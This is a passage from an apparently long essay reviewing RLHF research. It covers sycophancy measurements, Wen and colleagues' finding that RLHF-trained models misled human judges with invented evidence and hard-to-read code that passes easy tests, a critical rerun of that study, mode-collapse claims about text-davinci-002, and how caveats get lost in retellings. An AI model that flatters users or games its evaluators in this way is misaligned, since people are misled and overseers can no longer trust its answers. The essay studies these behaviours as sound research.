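| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
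| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Social sycophancy was 27 to 35 points higher after SFT than in the base models, and preference training then changed it by no more than 4 points. Across all three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's final stage of reinforcement learning caused the largest later increase, raising agreement with opinions by 11.7 points, although most of its rewards came from programs that check answers.

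The base models agreed with users' opinions about 72% of the time, well above the rates for OpenAI's base models. The scoring differed, since an AI judge read the answers and the researchers dropped unclear ones. The base models may also differ because developers now include examples of instructions in pretraining.

Huang and Cai (2026) found evidence for the effect of such data in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines on short moral dilemmas, such as whether it was wrong to bake peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, had the user disagree or make a neutral remark, and asked for a second verdict. The neutral remark was an important control because at one point in pretraining, OLMo 3 7B abandoned 46% of its verdicts without any pressure.

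Before OLMo 3 7B was trained on instruction data, a user's disagreement made it 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict than a neutral remark did. Within 2,000 steps of adding that data, still before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the effect had risen to 59 points. In another open model, Apertus 8B, the effect stayed small until SFT, when it rose from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 model lines, the effect typically changed by 11 points, up or down, between the base model and the final one.

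These studies disagree about how readily base models give in, and the results depend heavily on the test. In Yao's test, the Llama 3.1 8B base model usually kept its answer after a simple objection. In Yang's test, the same model, which is the base for Tulu 3, abandoned 59% of its correct answers. Yang's team used longer rebuttals and free-form answers, so the model may have been responding to the arguments or just continuing the text. Huang and Cai also found that most base models gave in, but the researchers had written the verdicts that the models abandoned.

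The evidence is stronger that RLHF is not the only source of sycophancy, and often not the main one. However, none of the three lines in Yang's study used PPO with a reward model trained on human choices, so the study provides little evidence about the size of the effect in the early RLHF models. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that stronger models wrote much of the SFT data. Those models had already been trained on human preferences and could have passed on their behavior through the examples.

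### Teaching a model to convince its judges

Sycophancy relies on what a user already believes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked whether ordinary RLHF also makes models better at getting people to accept wrong answers. They trained two 7B models with PPO, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs.

For questions about the passages, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and another on Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They had noticed that people checking a program usually tried only a few simple tests.

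They then had people judge answers from before and after PPO. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
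|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specialized reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved accuracy, but the question-answering model made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence afterward. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but more likely to pass the judges' tests. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so they were not simply being careless.

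Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard RLHF, whereas earlier experiments had deliberately trained models to deceive. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. The programming experiment is weaker evidence about RLHF because its reward rule directly encouraged passing easy tests.

### Restoring the missing text

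In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment. They reran its code for the passages with the Chatbot Arena reward model and reproduced the original training pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each favored one letter, either A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time. The original pre-PPO model also favored one letter, choosing B on 88.5% of questions.

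They traced this to how the code shortened the passages. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code limited them to 482. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that about 86% to 88% of questions had lost the information needed to answer them. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage. The policy therefore usually had to guess, and the reward model could score only how plausible its argument sounded. This fits the original accuracy of about 50%, which is what guessing would give.

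Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, and the reward rose too, so the policy was now earning reward partly by answering correctly.

To test the effect of the missing text, they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that learning to answer correctly required the full text. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline must have depended partly on the older model or the prompt format.

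The rerun is also limited to one of the three original settings, and the researchers had the resources for only a few runs, each of which took eight high-end processors about three days. Most importantly, no people judged the new answers. The original study's central finding was that people accepted more wrong answers, and that could still happen if a more accurate model also became more persuasive when wrong.

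The programming result is also untested. The experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but Chandna's team would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimizing for approval can give a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on feedback from users. But they object that this experiment doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary RLHF with paid annotators.

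In a reply published with an earlier version of the rerun, the original team maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as unintended. They said that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the largest labs may face the same problem. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people who don't have time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither choice, and that judges in the earlier work it followed had other information. The human judges in the original study could also read the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to represent.

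## How qualified results became accepted facts

Many people know these findings only from abstracts, surveys and online discussion, where the conditions attached to a result are easily lost. Anthropic reported a gain for its two largest models, and others later described it as a general benefit of alignment training. OpenAI noticed a data threshold in its reward models, and a survey later presented that threshold as a requirement for PPO. A model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF became a standard example of how RLHF makes writing repetitive.

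The retellings were often nearly right, however, and some of the confusion began with the original authors.

### How a bonus for two models grew

Bai and colleagues (2022) describe the effect of RLHF on ordinary capability tests several times in the opening pages of their paper, and the descriptions don't match. *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) later gave a summary of the result that doesn't exactly match any of them.

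| Where the claim appears | Models covered | Effect of RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's caption to its chart of average scores | All sizes | Zero-shot scores fall for small models and rise for larger ones |
| Anthropic's list of contributions | 13B and 52B | Better zero-shot scores, the same few-shot scores |
| Anthropic's summary of evaluations | "12B and 52B" | Better "in every case except for TriviaQA" |
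| Anthropic's introduction | Large models | Better on "virtually all evaluations" |
| Anthropic's abstract | No size given | Better on "almost all NLP evaluations" |
| Survey by Wang and colleagues | 13B and 52B | A bonus on "nearly all zero-shot and few-shot evaluations" |

The abstract omits that small models got worse and that the gain disappeared when the prompt included solved examples. The survey includes the model sizes but adds a few-shot gain that Anthropic's list of contributions rules out. Wang's team may have been following the paper's sentence about TriviaQA, which comes right after a reference to both the zero-shot and few-shot charts and doesn't distinguish between them.

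A gain that disappears when the prompt contains examples, as in the few-shot result, probably doesn't reflect new knowledge. Training on Anthropic's data also doesn't reliably raise test scores. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the helpfulness comparisons from that data lowered its average on five tests from 76.9 to 71.5, although the model had already been through alignment training.

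The same passage of the survey changes other findings less. Bai and colleagues reported roughly log-linear trends in reward model accuracy, "though we encounter some idiosyncrasies", and the survey omits that caveat. They also concluded that larger reward models are more robust than smaller ones, while the survey describes the larger models as "substantially more robust". The survey repeats the square-root relation between reward and KL divergence unchanged, including the word "approximately".

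### How a threshold for reward models became a rule for PPO

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons showed "very little improvement over near-chance loss". *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*, a practical guide by Szep, Rueckert and colleagues (2024), says that "at least 2k preference pairs are necessary for PPO to move beyond baseline loss".

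PPO learns from the reward model's scores, not from preference pairs, and the loss in question is the reward model's. The guide's shorthand is partly fair, because a policy can't learn much from a reward model that performs at chance, and OpenAI saw the same threshold in gold scores after optimization. But the threshold applies equally to best-of-n sampling, which uses the same reward models. A reader using the guide to choose between PPO and another method could take a general need for data to be a weakness of PPO.

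The guide also leaves out where the labels came from. OpenAI's gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher, so the labels contained no random mistakes. If the preferred answer is the more detailed one 60% of the time with perfect labels, that figure falls to 55% when a quarter of the labels are wrong. The reward model then has to detect an edge of 5 points over chance instead of 10, which takes about four times as many comparisons. The threshold for human labels could therefore be well above 2,000. It could also be lower for reward models pretrained on web votes, as Anthropic's were.

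Szep and colleagues describe the threshold as "independent of the reward model size". Gao and colleagues had written more cautiously that larger models did not appear to reach it substantially earlier, and they warned in a footnote that this might be an artifact of the setup. The guide omits that warning.

The same paragraph of the guide includes the finding that larger models do not overfit faster, but omits that OpenAI compared only two policy sizes. A table elsewhere in the guide lists the data requirement for alignment with reinforcement learning as more than 100,000 samples. The two figures can both be right if one is a bare minimum and the other a typical amount, but they differ by a factor of 50 and the guide doesn't reconcile them.

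### The repetitive model that OpenAI had trained another way

In November 2022 a researcher who writes as Janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Mode collapse means that a model keeps producing nearly the same output when many different ones would be reasonable. The post's title originally included the words "due to RLHF".

Janus asked the model "are bugs real?" and got almost the same noncommittal answer each time, often with more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favored 97. The older base model davinci gave the numbers fairly even probabilities, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest.

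The repetition was hard to remove. Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and raising it from 1 to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text turned into nonsense before it became more varied. Janus also rewrote sentences in the middle of an answer and let the model continue. The model usually accommodated the change, then returned to nearly the same ending.

Janus later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF, then changed the original post's title and added a correction. A separate post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, was meant to publicize the correction. Janus had talked to dozens of people over several months about behavior "due to RLHF" without anyone objecting, and apologized for contributing to a "misinformation cascade".

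OpenAI had made the mistake easy by using the name InstructGPT both for the PPO-trained models in its paper and for the models it offered to customers. In a side note to the announcement, it mentioned that the customer models used a "similar but slightly different" training method. OpenAI later explained that it had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7, whereas its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with PPO. The data-labeling company Scale gave the same account in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, so the correct description was not hard to find by then.

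RLHF may still have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told one reader that the highly rated outputs used to train it came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned to imitate their behavior. OpenAI did not say how it had trained the earlier models.

### Whether RLHF reduces variety

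The correction left open whether RLHF causes mode collapse. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a follow-up from Conjecture, where Janus had done the original work, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003. It found that the RLHF model did not show the preference for 97 on Janus's first prompt. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, than the RLHF model. The older davinci model also reproduced one of Janus's stranger examples, a story that kept ending with the narrator leaving.

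The post also gives a theoretical reason to expect little collapse. RLHF includes a KL penalty, and two distributions with a small enough KL divergence between them must have similar entropy. But the penalty is a weak safeguard in practice. If a model at first picks each integer from 0 to 100 with equal probability and ends up always answering 97, its KL divergence on that prompt is log 101, or 4.6 nats. With the coefficient Anthropic used, the penalty would be less than 0.005 points of reward.

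Readers raised good objections. One pointed out that davinci was not the base model for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, so the author switched the main comparison to their actual base model, code-davinci-002. Another found that text-davinci-003 kept writing rhymed, sentimental verse even when asked for something else, while text-davinci-002 changed forms easily.

The same reader argued that entropy measured one token at a time can miss the kind of sameness people notice. Suppose a model writes ten-sentence stories and chooses evenly among eight wordings for each sentence. It can produce more than a billion different texts, and its entropy will look normal even if every story ends at a wedding party. An earlier RLHF model had in fact become known for steering its stories to wedding parties.

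Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, comparing open models after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF. RLHF helped the models perform better on unfamiliar inputs but made their outputs less varied on several measures. Older evidence came from OpenAI, which deliberately optimized a summarization policy too far in 2020. The policy's summaries followed a single template and repeated misspellings such as "postponees".

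The general belief that RLHF makes models less varied has held up, but text-davinci-002 is not direct evidence for it, because that model was fine-tuned on highly rated outputs instead. Its repetitiveness shows that this kind of fine-tuning can also reduce variety. The online essay *Generative AI mode collapse* accordingly attributes the loss of variety to post-training "like RLHF or instruction-tuning".

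### Why caveats disappear

Some caveats are in footnotes, which few people read. Bai and colleagues reported in their main text that crowdworkers preferred Anthropic's best model to professional writers about 57% of the time, but they used a footnote to warn that this figure might not represent performance on real-world tasks. OpenAI's warning about the 2,000-comparison threshold is also in a footnote. Surveys then have to compress each paper into a paragraph or two. In one version of their survey, Wang and colleagues told readers that they "may not need to read the papers themselves".

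Closed models make errors harder to catch. Anyone with an account could see that text-davinci-002 was repetitive, but only OpenAI knew how it had been trained, and RLHF was a plausible explanation for the repetition. Outsiders can also lose access to these models. In 2023, soon after the follow-up tests, OpenAI began withdrawing code-davinci-002, the base model needed for the comparison.

Open studies often share data, which is a different weakness. The teams of Havrilla, Eisenstein and Tang all used both OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. Their agreement is good evidence that a result doesn't depend on one team's code. It is weaker evidence that the result would hold with different labelers, because a bias in the original labels would affect all three projects. Many teams also use OpenAI's models as judges, so a shared bias toward long answers can make separate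 experiments agree.

### Why reruns are rare

Reinforcement learning results were already hard to reproduce before anyone applied the method to chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) trained simulated robots with one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that they could have come from different algorithms. Separate codebases for the same algorithm also gave different results.

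RLHF results can also depend on random seeds and implementation details. The two failed Pythia runs differed from the successful ones only in their seeds, and the rebuilt 2019 code behaved differently from the original until Huang's team matched the details of one optimizer. RLHF experiments are harder to repeat than simulated-robot experiments because they need a large model and someone to judge its answers, while a simulated robot takes little compute to train and the simulator computes its true score.

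The rerun of the experiment on misleading answers shows how much time and computing this takes. Chandna and colleagues needed about eight Nvidia A100 processors for three days per run. They could do only one run at a time and often waited days for the machines. At that rate, running five seeds each for the original and corrected setups would take 240 processor-days and at least a month, and they would still have to pay people to judge the answers. Partly because of these limits, they skipped a comparison that would have separated the effect of using a newer model from the effect of letting it reason first.

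Their rerun also began by accident. They had planned to extend the original experiment with AI feedback, but became suspicious when their trained models kept choosing the same answer letter. The missing text might have gone unnoticed if they had not wanted to build on the paper, or if its authors had not released their code.

Publication was slow too. The project started during a 2024 internship. The team contacted the original authors, then held back the results for a time, partly because of their limited computing budget. They eventually released what they had as a blog post. Nostalgebraist's rerun of the sycophancy test and the reconstruction of OpenAI's 2019 code were also blog posts.

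These cases suggest that the rewards for publishing failed replications are weak. A team can spend months rerunning someone else's experiments and get only a partial result, when it could have used the same computing time to develop a new method. The cases don't establish that the field punishes people for publishing this work. They contain no evidence that a journal or conference rejected it, and ICLR accepted two of the three posts for its blog track.

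Blog posts also have advantages. Nostalgebraist's readers suggested explanations that could be checked within days, and the Conjecture post got a better baseline from its comments. But a correction doesn't necessarily reach the people who believed the original claim. The Conjecture post observes that the link between RLHF and mode collapse "has stuck", and that several later posts assumed it.

### When a simplified claim is good enough

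The early authors deserve some credit for stating limits on their findings. Gao and colleagues attached warnings to several results besides the threshold, and Bai and colleagues cautioned against extending conclusions from small models to large ones. Later writers could have found most of the missing conditions by reading further, with Anthropic's abstract as the main exception.

Some simplified claims have also turned out to be useful. Szep and colleagues advise that doubling the preference data helps more than making the reward model four times larger. Their example comes from OpenAI's artificial labels, where a 680M reward model trained on 16,000 comparisons beat a 3B one trained on 8,000. The advice has more support than the one source they cite, because Anthropic's formula, fitted to human judgments of dialogue, gives almost the same tradeoff if its logarithms and OpenAI's example are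 taken at face value. By that formula, doubling the data helps as much as making the model about 4.4 times larger, which is also the size difference between the two OpenAI models.

In the Qwen team's experiments, a 7B reward model did slightly worse on knowledge questions than a 72B one, despite training on about a hundred times as many comparisons. More comparisons may not make up for facts that a small model never learned, though the two datasets also differed in content.

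Whether a simplification does harm depends on what people use it for. In 2022, a company deciding whether to build a chatbot could reasonably conclude from Anthropic's abstract that RLHF need not severely damage a large model's performance. The abstract is weak evidence that safety training doesn't reduce performance at all, because the effect depends on the baseline, the tests and the type of training.

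One reader of the Conjecture post suggested that Janus might be "right for the wrong reasons" about mode collapse. The mistake about the cause hardly mattered to someone who only wanted to know whether chatbots write repetitively, but it could mislead a developer looking for a remedy. A developer who blamed RLHF and switched to fine-tuning on highly rated outputs would have chosen the method OpenAI had used for text-davinci-002, the model Janus had studied.
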